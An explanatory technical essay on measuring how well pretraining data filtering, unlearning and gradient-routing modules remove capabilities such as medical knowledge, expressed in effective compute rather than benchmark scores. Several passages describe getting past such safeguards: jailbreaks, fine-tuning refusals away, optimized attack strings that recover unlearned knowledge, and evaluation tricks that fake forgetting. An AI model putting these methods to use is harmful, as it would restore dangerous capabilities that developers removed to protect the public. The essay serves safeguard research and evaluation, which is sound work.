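# Measuring AI Safeguard Strength in Effective Compute Rather Than Benchmark Scores

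## Background: removing a capability and the link between compute and loss

Large language models learn their abilities from the text they train on, including some that developers don't want to make available, such as detailed knowledge of how to work with dangerous viruses. Several kinds of safeguard try to keep such knowledge out of a model or confine it to parts that the developer can delete. Effective compute measures how well these safeguards work. It is the amount of computation needed to train an ordinary model to the same level of ability in the subject as the safeguarded model.

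In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) tried to remove medical ability by training a series of models on educational web pages with the medical text cut out. They used medicine as a stand-in for dangerous subjects because the models they could train were too small to show anything about those subjects. The drop in medical ability can be measured by test scores or by compute. The largest filtered models scored close to chance on two sets of medical exam questions. At predicting medical text, the most strictly filtered of those models was about level with an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the compute.

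The forget domain is the subject the developer wants to remove from the model, here medicine. The retain domain is everything the model should stay good at. Biology is in the retain domain but closely related to medicine, so Rathi and Radford monitored it for signs that their filter was removing too much.

The compute figure needs more explanation than an exam score because it depends on a regular pattern in how language models improve with training.

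### Loss and training compute

During training, a model receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or a fragment of one) that could come next. The loss on a token is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next, so a lower loss means a better prediction. The loss on a text is the average over its tokens, measured in nats when the logarithm is natural. A loss of 2.5 nats corresponds to a typical probability of about 8% on the right token, and a loss of 2.3 nats to about 10%.

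Researchers can average a model's loss over any text they choose, so they can measure it separately for each subject without writing exam questions. Rathi and Radford used medical research articles for the forget domain, biology preprints for the neighboring subject, and papers from physics, mathematics and philosophy archives for the rest.

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations in the whole training run, in units of FLOP (floating-point operations). The usual shortcut for estimating it comes from Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*. As a token passes forward through the network, each parameter, meaning each of the network's adjustable numbers, takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition. Working backward to find out how each parameter should change costs about twice as much again. That makes six operations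 per parameter per token, so a model with N parameters and D training tokens needs

C ≈ 6 × N × D.

A developer with a fixed budget can spend it on a large model and little text or on a small model and a lot of text. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models to find the best split, which goes by the name "compute-optimal". They concluded that parameters and tokens should grow in equal proportion, at about 20 tokens per parameter. Putting D = 20N into the shortcut gives

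C ≈ 120 × N².

A model with one billion parameters then needs 20 billion tokens and about 1.2 × 10²⁰ FLOP, and doubling the model's size quadruples the compute. As a demonstration, Hoffmann and colleagues trained Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. They used the same compute budget as for an earlier model, Gopher, which had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens. Chinchilla scored 67.6% on a broad exam benchmark, compared with 60% for Gopher.

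Companies often train small models past the compute-optimal ratio of tokens to parameters, because a small model takes little compute to run afterward. Meta trained Llama 3 8B, for instance, on about 1,900 tokens per parameter, according to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026). The formula with N² would understate its training compute by a factor of about 95. Rathi and Radford trained their models, which range from 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters, at the compute-optimal ratio, so they can convert between model size and training compute.

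### Why a small change in loss is a large change in compute

A scaling law is a fitted curve that gives loss as a function of compute (or of model size, or of data). In its simplest form it is a power law:

L = k × C^(−a),

where k is a constant and a is the exponent. Plotted with logarithms on both axes it is a straight line with slope −a. Kaplan and colleagues found an exponent of 0.050 for compute, and that number has held up well. *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026) includes a survey of later work, and almost every pure power law in it has an exponent near 0.05.

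Because the exponent is so small, loss falls slowly as compute grows. Ten times the compute multiplies the loss by 10^(−0.05), or 0.89, a reduction of about 11%. Doubling the compute reduces the loss by about 3%, and halving the loss would take 2²⁰, or about a million, times the compute. Measuring safeguards requires the reverse calculation, from loss to compute. If a model's loss is 10% higher than it should be, an ordinary model would reach that loss with about one-seventh of the compute. A modest rise in loss can therefore correspond to a very large slowdown, and a small error in the loss can cause a large error in the estimated slowdown.

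A pure power law cannot hold forever, because it heads toward a loss of zero and real text is never perfectly predictable. Hoffmann and colleagues therefore added a floor, the irreducible loss E:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β.

The second term falls as the model grows, and the third falls as the data grow. The exponent for compute, about 0.154, is about three times the one from 2020, but it applies only to the part of the loss above the floor. For example, with corrected constants that other researchers published later, the formula gives a model with one billion parameters and 20 billion training tokens a loss of about 2.53 nats, of which 1.82 is the floor. Ten times the compute, split evenly between size and data, cuts the remaining 0.71 by about a third, to 0.47. The total loss falls by a little under 10%, to 2.29, which is close to what the simple power law predicts.

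The exact numbers in the 2020 and 2022 papers are now out of date. Kaplan and colleagues (2020) advised using most of any additional compute to make the model larger. With ten times the compute, they recommended a model 5.5 times larger, trained on only 1.8 times as much text. Hoffmann and colleagues (2022) disagreed, and attributed the difference partly to the earlier team's use of the same training length and learning-rate schedule for every model, which made short runs look worse than they had to.

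*Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) rebuilt the data from a published plot and found that the Chinchilla team's printed constants fit it badly, because the fitting program had stopped too early. The printed constants implied about 70 tokens per parameter, whereas the team had used 20. The refit, which is the source of the corrected constants above, brought the ratio back to about 20. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues, 2025) later found that the parameter counts in the 2022 paper were ambiguous by up to 15%, but that this hardly affected the ratio.

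More recent work questions the formula itself, which adds separate terms for size and data and so assumes that the benefit of more data does not depend on model size. *Skaling* (Videau, Youbi-Idrissi et al., 2026) tested this assumption on two large grids of training runs and found errors of several percent when a model had far too much or far too little data for its size. It raised the sum of the two terms to a fitted power, and this one extra constant cut the prediction error outside the fitted range by a factor of 1.5 to 3. In its fits, the best ratio of tokens to parameters falls as compute grows on one dataset and rises on the other. The paper also warns that its runs do not determine the loss floor. *Neural Scaling Universality* (2026) refits the Chinchilla data with the exponents fixed in advance and gets about 36 tokens per parameter. A ratio of 20 is therefore best treated as a sensible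 convention for experiments, accurate to within a small factor.

### Three ways to take a subject out of a model

Data filtering acts before the model has learned anything. A classifier, usually a much smaller model, labels the training text, and the developer leaves out whatever it marks as belonging to the forget domain. The simplest version drops whole documents, which discards a lot of harmless text and can miss a medical sentence in an article about something else. Models can learn from such fragments. Rathi and Radford recall that GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, learned some French from stray phrases in English pages, so they filtered individual tokens instead. With loss masking, the medical tokens stay in the text as context, but the model gets no training signal for predicting them. Token removal also replaces them with a blank placeholder, which hides the content completely but leaves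 gaps in the surrounding sentences. With either method, the developer has to choose how strict the classifier should be, and a stricter setting removes more medical text but also more biology. The classifier also detects text about medicine, which is only roughly the same as the text that teaches a model medicine.

Unlearning starts from a finished model that already knows the subject and trains it further to remove that knowledge. In RMU (representation misdirection for unlearning), one of the stronger methods, the extra training pushes the model's internal activity on forget-domain text toward a random direction while keeping its activity on other text about the same. The developer does not have to repeat the original training run, but the knowledge is hard to remove because that run spread it through the network and nobody knows exactly where it is.

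Deletable modules get around this by deciding in advance where the knowledge will go. The technique behind them is gradient routing, which Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, introduced. In ordinary training, every piece of text produces a gradient, a list of small corrections that applies to every parameter. Gradient routing multiplies those corrections by a mask that depends on the text, so that forget-domain text changes mainly one chosen region of the network. The forward pass, in which the model makes its predictions, stays as it was. Their recipe has three steps:

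- Expand: add new neurons to some layers of the model.
- Route: train from scratch, and on forget-domain tokens shrink the corrections to the original neurons, or even reverse them, so that the new neurons do the learning.
- Ablate: delete the new neurons, then train briefly on retain-domain text to repair the damage.

Cloud and colleagues argue that routing has an advantage over filtering with the same labels, because routing also catches related text that nobody labeled. When they routed only the token "California" to a single internal dimension of a model, that dimension came to represent Oregon, Texas and Sacramento too. They call this effect absorption. It matters because real labels are never complete, and with filtering, the model trains on everything the filter misses.

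*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) built on this with GRAM (gradient-routed auxiliary modules), a method that gives each sensitive subject its own small block of neurons in every layer. Biology text updates the biology block more often than it updates the general parameters, which the method sometimes freezes. Training on general text occasionally switches on a random block, so that the model works whichever blocks are present later. A developer can then delete the virology block from the public version of the model and keep it in the version for a vetted laboratory. With four blocks, a single training run gives sixteen possible versions of the model, which would take sixteen runs with filtering.

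### Removal and suppression

A model can do badly at medicine because it lacks the knowledge (removal) or because something stops it from expressing the knowledge it has (suppression). Cloud and colleagues make the same distinction between models that lack the internal mechanisms for a task and models that merely perform poorly at it.

A model that has lost a capability and one that only suppresses it can look identical on an ordinary test. The usual way to tell them apart is to fine-tune the model (train it a little further) on text from the forget domain and see how fast the ability returns. Rathi and Radford measured how much of this training each model needed to match an unfiltered one, which is called the recovery cost. Unlearning tends to do badly on this test. Roland and colleagues found that a model unlearned with a method called MaxEnt recovered to nearly the level of an ordinary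 model, and they concluded that the method had taught it to suppress the knowledge.

Any model will learn medicine given enough medical text, even if it was first trained without any. Quick recovery therefore suggests that the capability was only suppressed if the model recovers it faster than a model trained without medical text learns it. This is why researchers usually treat filtering the training data as the standard for other methods, even though a filter with poor labels lets some medical text through.

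The more familiar safeguards, refusal training and output classifiers, do not try to remove a capability. Refusal training teaches a model to turn down certain requests. An output classifier is a separate program that screens the model's answers and blocks harmful ones. Roland and colleagues describe both as "behavioral layers" over knowledge that the model still has. Users can sometimes get past them with a jailbreak, a prompt worded to avoid triggering them, and someone who holds a copy of the model can fine-tune the refusals away or run it without the classifier. Because the classifier doesn't change the model's parameters, it has no effect on the model's loss on medical text.

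## What benchmark scores show about removal and where they fail

Researchers usually test whether a model has lost knowledge of a subject by giving it an exam. Rathi and Radford gave their largest models, with 1.8 billion parameters, three multiple-choice exams in medicine. MedMCQA comes from Indian medical entrance exams, and MedQA-USMLE has clinical questions in the style of the US licensing exam. The third was the medical part of MMLU, a collection of exams in many subjects. They used other parts of MMLU to check what the models had kept.

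The filtered models scored close to chance on two exams, MedMCQA and MedQA-USMLE. Outside medicine, they matched the unfiltered baseline, except that token filtering slightly lowered their biology scores.

The researchers also trained the models to chat and asked them medical questions that people often search for online. Another language model, Claude Sonnet 4, judged whether each answer was relevant, fluent and factually correct. Token filtering made the answers much worse. The paper's main text reports that relevance and fluency fell by a factor of 4 and correctness by a factor of 10, but a figure caption gives factors of 3 and "up to" 20. In a single run, all the models did about equally well on general, non-medical instructions.

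When asked how adults usually get botulism, the baseline model correctly answered that it comes from contaminated food. The model trained with document filtering also gave food as the source but named the wrong bacteria. The model trained with loss masking attributed botulism to bullying, peer pressure and social media, and the model trained with token removal described it as a kind of cell division.

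Benchmarks work as a rough check of removal, but they are much less useful for measuring how much a safeguard removed or which of two safeguards removed more.

### Scores stop at chance

With four choices per question, guessing earns 25%. If a model knows the answers to a fraction k of the questions and guesses the rest, its expected score is

score = 25% + 75% × k.

The biology part of WMDP (the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy), a widely used multiple-choice benchmark on dangerous biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, has about 1,300 questions. On an exam of that size, luck alone moves a guesser's score by about 1.2 percentage points either way. A model that knows 3% of the answers and guesses the rest will average about 27%, which is hard to distinguish from the 25% expected from guessing alone. Exam scores therefore can't be used to rank safeguards that each bring a model down to this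 level. Rathi and Radford's document filtering and token removal both left models near chance on MedMCQA, although the compute slowdown was about 30 times for document filtering and about 7,000 times for token removal.

However, tests reach their floors at different points. On MedQA-USMLE and the medical part of MMLU, the token-filtered models still scored lower than the document-filtered one. Free-response questions also separated them, because guessing doesn't produce the 25% score it does on four-option multiple choice. But the judge's instructions for the free-response test said a response could be correct without answering the question, so a true but useless statement could pass.

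If a model can't beat guessing on medical questions, a developer who has already trained and tested it can reasonably say that it hardly matters which filter was used. That result is less help to someone choosing a filter for a model a hundred times larger, because the weaker filter may no longer keep the score at chance.

### Small models have nothing to lose

An exam can show that filtering removed knowledge only if the unfiltered model does well on it. Rathi and Radford tried the medical exams on their smaller models but dropped them because the unfiltered baselines were too weak to show whether filtering had any effect. Even 1.8-billion-parameter models did poorly on the exams after training on ordinary web text, so the researchers used educational web pages instead. They then fine-tuned the models on about 122,000 practice questions, which raised accuracy on held-out questions of the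 same kind from 23% to 66%.

As a result, they have exam scores for only one model size, but they measured loss at six. Their finding that filtering removes more from larger models is based on the loss measurements.

Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) ran into the same problem in *Beyond Data Filtering*, where they developed a variant of gradient routing and used it to remove biology from a 254-million-parameter model they had trained on English Wikipedia. They considered their models too small for meaningful results on WMDP, so they used loss instead, and warned that it might not reflect performance on real tasks. Roland and colleagues, whose models went up to 5 billion parameters, also used loss, but because earlier work had found it a strong predictor of task performance. They add that it "may not give a complete picture".

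Training larger models gives benchmark scores more room to fall when knowledge is removed. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien and colleagues showed that filtering brought a model of about 7 billion parameters close to chance on WMDP. But every filter requires its own training run from scratch, and measuring a trend requires several model sizes for each filter. An easier exam would require less compute and give small models' scores some room to fall, but it would test little of the expert knowledge that worries developers.

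### Points on an exam are not evenly spaced

In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) used a classifier to score training documents for harmful information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and removed those that scored above a threshold. They then trained pairs of models from scratch, one on the unfiltered data and one on the filtered data. They drew the filtered data from a larger pool so that both models saw the same number of documents.

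At the threshold they chose, accuracy on WMDP fell from 33.7% to 30.8%, with an uncertainty of 0.4 points on each figure. None of the tests of harmless abilities, which included ordinary chemistry and biology questions, showed a significant drop. The headline result is a reduction of 33%, which comes from subtracting the 25% that guessing would earn:

(30.8 − 25) / (33.7 − 25) = 5.8 / 8.7 ≈ 0.67.

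The same result can be described as a drop of 2.9 points, a 9% cut in raw accuracy, or the loss of a third of the model's margin over guessing. The last is the most sensible measure, but it divides one small number by another, which magnifies the errors. If the 0.4-point uncertainties are independent standard errors, the reduction is about 33%, give or take 5 or 6 percentage points.

Subtracting chance accuracy corrects the zero point of the scale, but equal differences in score still may not reflect equal differences in capability. Accuracy counts every question equally, so it depends on the exam's mix of easy and hard questions. The same two models could differ by 33% on one exam and 15% on another that covers the same subject. For the same reason, a 33% reduction on weapons questions and a 33% reduction on medical questions need not reflect the same amount of removal.

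Loss is unevenly spaced too, which is why Roland and colleagues convert their losses into compute. In principle, researchers could do the same with exam scores by training a series of ordinary models, plotting their scores against training compute, and finding the compute at which an ordinary model does as badly as the filtered one. Uneven spacing is therefore a reason to convert to compute, but not in itself a reason to prefer loss to exams. However, the conversion needs a score that rises steadily with compute. Near chance the curve is almost flat, so a wide range of amounts of compute would match the same score.

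### Scores change with the way the question is put

In *Position*, Thaker, Hu and colleagues (2024) looked at 72 papers on unlearning from 2024 and found that 82% tested their models with separate sets of questions on the forget and retain domains. They argued that this rewards methods that merely detect which set a question comes from, and supported this by making small, harmless changes to the questions.

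The TOFU benchmark contains questions about invented authors, some of whom the model is supposed to forget. In one change to the test, Thaker and colleagues joined a question about a forgotten author to one about a retained author. A model trained to refuse questions about forgotten authors refused both. Another method uses a classifier to detect questions about forgotten authors, but the classifier let both through, and the model answered them correctly.

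They also took ordinary MMLU questions and replaced one wrong answer with "SARS-CoV-2", a term common in the text used for unlearning on WMDP. This should make no difference, and the original model generally did slightly better. But after unlearning with RMU, the model's accuracy fell by 28 points overall and by nearly 30 in college biology.

In their most damaging example, they wrote a filter that searched each question and answer for the names of authors the model was meant to forget and, if it found one, substituted a refusal. The filter scored at least 99.7% on forgetting and 100% on retaining, although it left the model's knowledge unchanged.

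*BLUR* (Hu, Kale and colleagues, 2025), a later paper from the same group, extended the tests to four benchmarks, confirming part of these findings and narrowing the rest. On two of the benchmarks, one about Harry Potter and one about celebrities, joined questions cut the models' scores on the retained half by a factor of two to three. Swapped answers were mainly a problem for RMU, whose score fell from 61% to 50%, while scores for the other methods hardly changed.

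Scores also depend on how researchers read off the model's answer. Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*, tested an attack that adds an optimized string of text to each question to bring back unlearned knowledge. On the biology questions in WMDP, the attack reached 53.9% when they took the answer letter the model gave the highest probability, but only 26.3% when they checked the text the model wrote.

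Some of the higher figure may not be recovered knowledge. Feng and colleagues optimized a similar string on a copy of a small model that they had deliberately overfitted to the test questions. Adding this string to the questions raised the original model's score from 39.9% to 53.8%, so the string itself was helping with the answers. Tests of unlearning can therefore underestimate the knowledge left in a model, or overestimate it when the attack itself adds knowledge.

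*Eight Methods to Evaluate Robust Unlearning in LLMs* (2024) gives an early example of the first error. It re-examined a model trained to forget the Harry Potter books and found that the gap between that model and the original shrank when the questions took the form of trivia. The survey *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) reports that unlearning research still has no common standard of evaluation, which makes studies hard to compare.

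These failures count less against exams for filtered models than they might seem to. Most arise because unlearning, or a program wrapped around the model, reacts to signs of a forbidden topic, and a model that never saw the topic has not learned to react this way. Thaker and colleagues also put their joined questions to a model retrained without the forgotten authors. It made up an answer about the forgotten author and answered correctly about the other one, as it should.

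Rathi and Radford also checked whether their results depended on how they read off a model's answer. They asked each model for a letter, and separately computed its loss on the text of every possible answer and took the answer with the lowest loss. The results followed the same pattern. Measuring loss instead of exam scores would still not solve the problem of suppression. Their model unlearned with RMU had a far higher loss on medical text than any of their filtered models, but the loss fell steeply after a few steps of fine-tuning.

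### What a benchmark can test that loss cannot

Loss measures how well a model predicts text, but people who misuse a model don't do so by having it predict research articles. Exams and free-response questions at least require the model to use what it knows. This difference matters particularly for loss masking, which interferes with almost exactly what loss on medical text measures. Rathi and Radford therefore call loss "privileged" and consider the question-based tests a fairer check. The collapse of the free-response answers is important evidence for their method because it shows that the damage goes beyond predicting medical words.

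Testing trained models on a task can also expose a filter that works badly despite a high classifier score. Chen and colleagues first compared their classifiers on documents written by a language model. The best one, a large model prompted with a description of harmful content, had an F1 score of 0.96 (F1 combines the share of harmful documents caught with the share of flagged documents that are harmful). Running it over all the training data would have cost too much, so they used it as a second check on documents that a smaller classifier had flagged. The model trained on the resulting data did slightly better on the weapons questions than the one trained on unfiltered data. The smaller classifier worked better alone. Chen and colleagues suspect that the artificial documents were too unlike real training data.

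Multiple-choice questions still bear little resemblance to misuse. Someone who wants to cause harm needs help with practical tasks, such as working out why a procedure failed or carrying out a plan with many steps. Tests that experts build around such tasks, or in which the model works as an agent with tools, resemble misuse much more closely than any measurement of loss does. They also measure what a model can look up or work out for itself, which loss on a fixed text leaves out. These tests are more relevant when a developer needs to know whether a finished model is safe to release.

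Benchmark scores don't help in comparing filters on small models. Rathi and Radford write that many existing evaluations either require abilities that appear only in large models or test for particular facts rather than capabilities. A developer who wants to choose a filter before paying for a large training run needs a measurement, such as loss, that still varies among models with a few hundred million parameters.

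## Defining the effective compute of a removed capability

The conversion from performance to compute comes from research on how much new techniques improve AI systems. In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) studied techniques that developers apply after a model's main training, such as teaching it to use a calculator or a web browser. These techniques help on different tests, and there is no obvious way to compare 10% more accuracy in mathematics with 10% more in general knowledge. They therefore estimated how much extra training compute would have brought the same improvement, and called this amount the compute-equivalent gain.

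### Compute-equivalent gain

The calculation has four steps:

1. Train an ordinary model with compute C, split in the best way between size and data, and measure its performance.
2. Measure the performance of a model trained with the same compute that also has the new technique.
3. Estimate C′, the compute an ordinary model would need to perform as well as the improved one.
4. Divide C′ by C.

Toolformer, for example, is a model with 6.7 billion parameters that can use a calculator, a search engine and other tools. It beat the much larger GPT-3 on tests of factual knowledge and mathematics, although GPT-3 was trained with about 20 times as much compute. Toolformer's gain on those tests is therefore more than 20.

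A gain in effective compute on one test may not carry over to others. Training a model to follow instructions, as OpenAI did with InstructGPT, improved instruction following as much as using more than 3,900 times the compute would have, but it brought no gain on many other language tasks. Safeguard measurements have the same limit. A slowdown of 7,000 times on medical text describes only the model's ability to predict medical text, and other tests of medical ability could give different figures.

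*Scaling laws for single-agent reinforcement learning* (2023) uses compute as the performance scale for a related reason. In reinforcement learning, a model learns by trial and error from a reward, which may not rise evenly with skill. In a game of aiming and dodging, for example, a player who is skilled enough to score 5 or 10 doesn't need much more skill to score 15 or 20. The paper replaces the score with "intrinsic performance", the least compute needed to reach that score with a model of any size from the same family. Researchers now use almost the same definition for safeguards.

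In *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) applied compute-equivalent gain to the main training run. A method that reaches a given loss with half the compute has a gain of 2. They estimated that the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, had a gain of about 7 over the older designs in their data. The 95% confidence interval was 3.3 to 46, so even a large, well-known improvement is hard to measure this way.

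Ho and colleagues also found that the gain from a single improvement can depend on scale. Hoffmann and colleagues' advice on how to split compute between model size and training data replaced earlier advice from Kaplan and colleagues. To measure the gain, Ho and colleagues took the lowest loss that each compute budget could reach under the older scaling law and calculated how much compute would reach the same loss under the newer one. Following the newer advice was equivalent to having about 1.75 times as much compute at the scale of GPT-2, and about 4 times as much at the scale of PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion parameters.

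*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) reports the same pattern for this change and for the move to transformers from LSTMs, an older design. It estimates that better methods have multiplied the effective compute of frontier developers by tens of thousands, and that of small-model developers by far less. An improvement of this kind can look modest in small experiments, and so can a safeguard whose effect grows with model size.

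### Matched baseline compute

Researchers calculate the effective compute of a removed capability by working backward from performance. They start with a model that performs worse than normal on the forget domain, then find how much compute would bring an ordinary model to the same level of performance.

Let L_b(C) be the baseline's loss on forget-domain text after training with compute C, and let L_f be the safeguarded model's loss on the same text. The matched baseline compute M is the amount that makes the two equal:

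L_b(M) = L_f.

On a plot of loss against compute, the effective compute is the amount at which the baseline curve reaches the safeguarded model's loss. The curve has to keep falling as compute increases, so that each loss corresponds to only one amount of compute.

M depends on the baseline as well as the safeguard. Suppose a developer measures the same filtered model against a baseline trained on twice as much medical data. That baseline learns medicine faster, so it reaches the filtered model's loss with less compute, and the filter looks stronger even though it hasn't changed. M also depends on whether the baseline with less compute is a smaller model that has finished training, as in Rathi and Radford's work, or a model of the same size partway through training, as in Roland and colleagues' work.

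Papers report M in three forms. If C is the compute of the full baseline run, then

compute ratio = M / C,

slowdown factor = C / M,

compute penalty = 1 − M / C.

Roland and colleagues use the ratio, Rathi and Radford use the slowdown, and Shilov and colleagues use the penalty. Rathi and Radford divide by the filtered run's compute instead of the baseline run's, which makes no difference when the two runs have the same budget.

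| Compute ratio | Slowdown factor | Compute penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 1.10 | 0.91 | −10% |
| 1 | 1 | 0% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 50% |
| 0.1 | 10 | 90% |
| 0.05 | 20 | 95% |
| 0.01 | 100 | 99% |
| 0.00014 | 7,000 | 99.986% |

The three forms carry the same information, but strong safeguards all have penalties near 100%, which makes large differences between them look small. Penalties of 95% and 99%, for example, correspond to slowdowns of 20 and 100 times. Rounding also loses more information near 100%. A penalty that rounds to 99% could correspond to a slowdown anywhere from 67 to 200 times, while one that rounds to 50% always corresponds to a slowdown very close to 2 times.

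Converting an average compute ratio to a slowdown doesn't give the average slowdown. If a safeguard leaves a compute ratio of 0.5 in one subject and 0.01 in another, the average ratio is 0.255, which converts to a slowdown of about 4. But the two slowdowns are 2 and 100, which average 51. Roland and colleagues average the ratios over all the forgotten subjects, so the subject with the weakest removal has the most influence on their figure, which is the more cautious choice for a safeguard. A geometric mean would avoid the discrepancy, since it gives a slowdown of about 14 whether the ratios or the slowdowns are averaged.

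### Why the slowdown can grow with scale

Suppose that the baseline and the filtered models both follow simple power laws on forget-domain text, with different constants:

baseline loss = A × C^(−a),

filtered loss = B × C^(−b).

For a filtered model trained with compute C, the matched baseline compute M satisfies

A × M^(−a) = B × C^(−b),

which gives

M = (A/B)^(1/a) × C^(b/a).

Dividing C by M gives the slowdown:

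slowdown = (B/A)^(1/a) × C^(1 − b/a).

If the exponents are equal, C drops out, and the filter causes the same slowdown at every scale. On a log-log plot, the two lines are parallel. If b is smaller than a, the filtered models improve more slowly than the baseline, so the lines move apart and the slowdown grows. Ten times the compute multiplies the slowdown by 10^(1 − b/a). If b is half of a, for instance, a hundred times the compute makes the slowdown ten times larger.

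*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) draws the same distinction for improvements in training. Some improvements would shift the whole line relating capability to the logarithm of compute, saving the same fraction of compute at any scale. Others would change the line's slope, saving a larger fraction at some scales than at others. The paper assumes a shift in its main estimates and leaves direct evidence on the slope to future work.

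Rathi and Radford found that filtered models had smaller exponents on medical text than the baseline, which is why their slowdown rises with model size. Roland and colleagues, who saw a similar trend, speculate that a small model lowers its loss on a removed subject such as cybersecurity mostly by learning how language works in general, which it can do from any text. In a larger model, more of the improvement would come from learning about cybersecurity itself, which the filtered model cannot do from the remaining text alone. This explanation fits the smaller exponents, because the baseline would have a source of improvement that the filtered model lacks and that matters more as models grow.

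A slowdown therefore means little without the scale at which researchers measured it. The 7,000-fold slowdown is for models with 1.8 billion parameters, and the same filter had a smaller effect on the smaller models in the series.

The formula is also unreliable at low compute. Two lines with different slopes must cross somewhere, and below the crossing point the formula gives a slowdown of less than 1. That would mean the filtered model had learned more medicine than the baseline, which is hardly plausible, so the simple power laws can only be approximations over a limited range.

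### Two directions of comparison

The slowdown measures how little compute the baseline needs to perform as badly as the filtered model. It is easy to confuse with how much more compute the filtered model needs to perform as well as the baseline, which might be called the catch-up factor. On the plot of loss against compute, the slowdown is the horizontal distance from the filtered model's point left to the baseline curve, and the catch-up factor is the horizontal distance from the baseline's point right to the filtered curve.

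An invented example shows how far apart they can be. Let a be 0.10 and b be 0.05, and suppose that one unit of compute gives the baseline a loss of 2 and the filtered model a loss of 3. For the slowdown, the baseline has to match a loss of 3:

2 × M^(−0.10) = 3, so M = (2/3)^10 ≈ 0.017.

The baseline gets there with 1.7% of the compute, a slowdown of about 58 times. For the catch-up factor, the filtered model has to reach a loss of 2 with some larger amount of compute X:

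3 × X^(−0.05) = 2, so X = (3/2)^20 ≈ 3,300.

The models and their losses are the same in both calculations, yet the answers are 58 and 3,300. In general, if the filtered model's loss is g times the baseline's at equal compute, the slowdown is g^(1/a) and the catch-up factor is g^(1/b), so

catch-up factor = slowdown^(a/b).

The slowdown and the catch-up factor agree only when the exponents are equal. When filtering flattens the curve, the catch-up factor is always larger and grows faster with compute. In the example, a hundredfold increase in compute raises the slowdown from 58 to about 580 and the catch-up factor from 3,300 to about 330,000.

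Rathi and Radford mix up the catch-up factor and the slowdown in their wording. The caption of their first figure describes the catch-up factor, which is the compute needed for a model trained on filtered data to match the loss of an unfiltered baseline. In the main text and appendix, they instead estimate how much compute a baseline would need to reach the filtered model's loss, so the 7,000 is a slowdown. The appendix adds a smaller confusion by defining the "relative compute slowdown" as the baseline's compute divided by the filtered model's. For the largest models that is about 1/7,000, the inverse of the headline figure and what Roland and colleagues would call a compute ratio.

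A reader who trusts the caption will attach the number to the wrong claim. If both curves were simple power laws and the filtered exponent were 10% smaller than the baseline's, a slowdown of 7,000 would correspond to a catch-up factor of about 19,000. If the filtered exponent were half the baseline's, the catch-up factor would be 49 million.

The slowdown is also much easier to measure than the catch-up factor. By the usual approximation, a compute-optimal model with 1.8 billion parameters takes about 4 × 10²⁰ FLOP to train. A baseline with one seven-thousandth of that compute would have around 22 million parameters and cost very little to train. Testing the catch-up factor would mean training a filtered model with at least 7,000 times the compute, or roughly 150 billion parameters and 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The catch-up factor may not even be finite. If filtering raises the loss floor on medical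 text above the baseline's current loss, no amount of compute spent on filtered data will close the gap. The slowdown still exists in that case, because a baseline trained with less compute would match the filtered model's higher loss.

Earlier work on improvements also uses both directions. Davidson and colleagues asked how much more compute the weaker model needs to catch up with the improved one. For the change in scaling laws, Ho and colleagues asked how much less compute the better method needs to match the worse one. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, raises a related difficulty. Better methods may reduce the compute needed for existing capabilities faster than they make new ones possible, and a single figure for effective compute doesn't separate the two effects.

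For a safeguard, the slowdown better describes the model a developer has already trained, because it places that model's medical ability on the scale of ordinary models. The catch-up factor is a forecast about later models trained on filtered data, which is useful to a developer who wants to know when such models might reach today's unfiltered level.

### Recovery cost

Neither number measures how much work an attacker would have to do. The catch-up factor is based on more training on the filtered text, where a model can learn medicine only from neighboring subjects and whatever the filter missed. An attacker with a copy of the model would fine-tune it on medical text, which teaches the subject directly. Recovery cost measures the amount of this fine-tuning.

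*The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) examines models that learn from the sequences of building blocks that make up proteins, with viral proteins removed from their training data. It counts a filtered model as recovered on a test once it performs as well as the unfiltered model. It measures the fine-tuning compute needed to reach that point in exaFLOPs (units of 10¹⁸ operations), and also converts it into the dollar cost of time on an Nvidia H100 chip. Because the study scores the models only every few hundred steps, it reports each result as a range.

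The slowdown from a safeguard and the fine-tuning needed to undo it are both measured in compute, but they can rank safeguards differently. Rathi and Radford's RMU model had a high medical loss, which would convert to a larger slowdown than any of their filters achieved, but the model took less fine-tuning to recover.

Roland and colleagues combine the two ideas in a measure called elicited forget performance. They fine-tune every model on the same small sample from the forget domain, about half a million tokens in their larger experiments, and then recalculate the compute ratio. Whereas recovery cost measures the training needed to reach a fixed level of ability, elicited forget performance measures the ability that returns after a fixed amount of training.

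### The compute penalty on retained subjects

The same conversion measures the safeguard's side effects when applied to text that the model should still be good at. Ideally, the penalty on this text is near zero.

A slowdown on the forget domain is hard to interpret without the compute ratio on the retain domain. If a developer stops an ordinary training run after 1% of its steps, the model has a compute ratio of about 0.01 on medicine, a 100-fold slowdown, even though it has no safeguard. Its ratio is also about 0.01 on everything else. Only the difference between the forget and retain domains shows that a method removed a particular subject.

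The penalty on retained subjects can also be negative. When Shilov and colleagues filtered biology out of their Wikipedia data, they kept the total amount of training the same, so the models saw more text on other subjects. On general knowledge, the filtered models did as well as a baseline with 10% to 15% more compute, depending on the filter, which makes the penalty −10% to −15%. SGTM (selective gradient masking), their variant of gradient routing, had a positive penalty on general knowledge, listed in the paper as 5% in some places and 6% in others.

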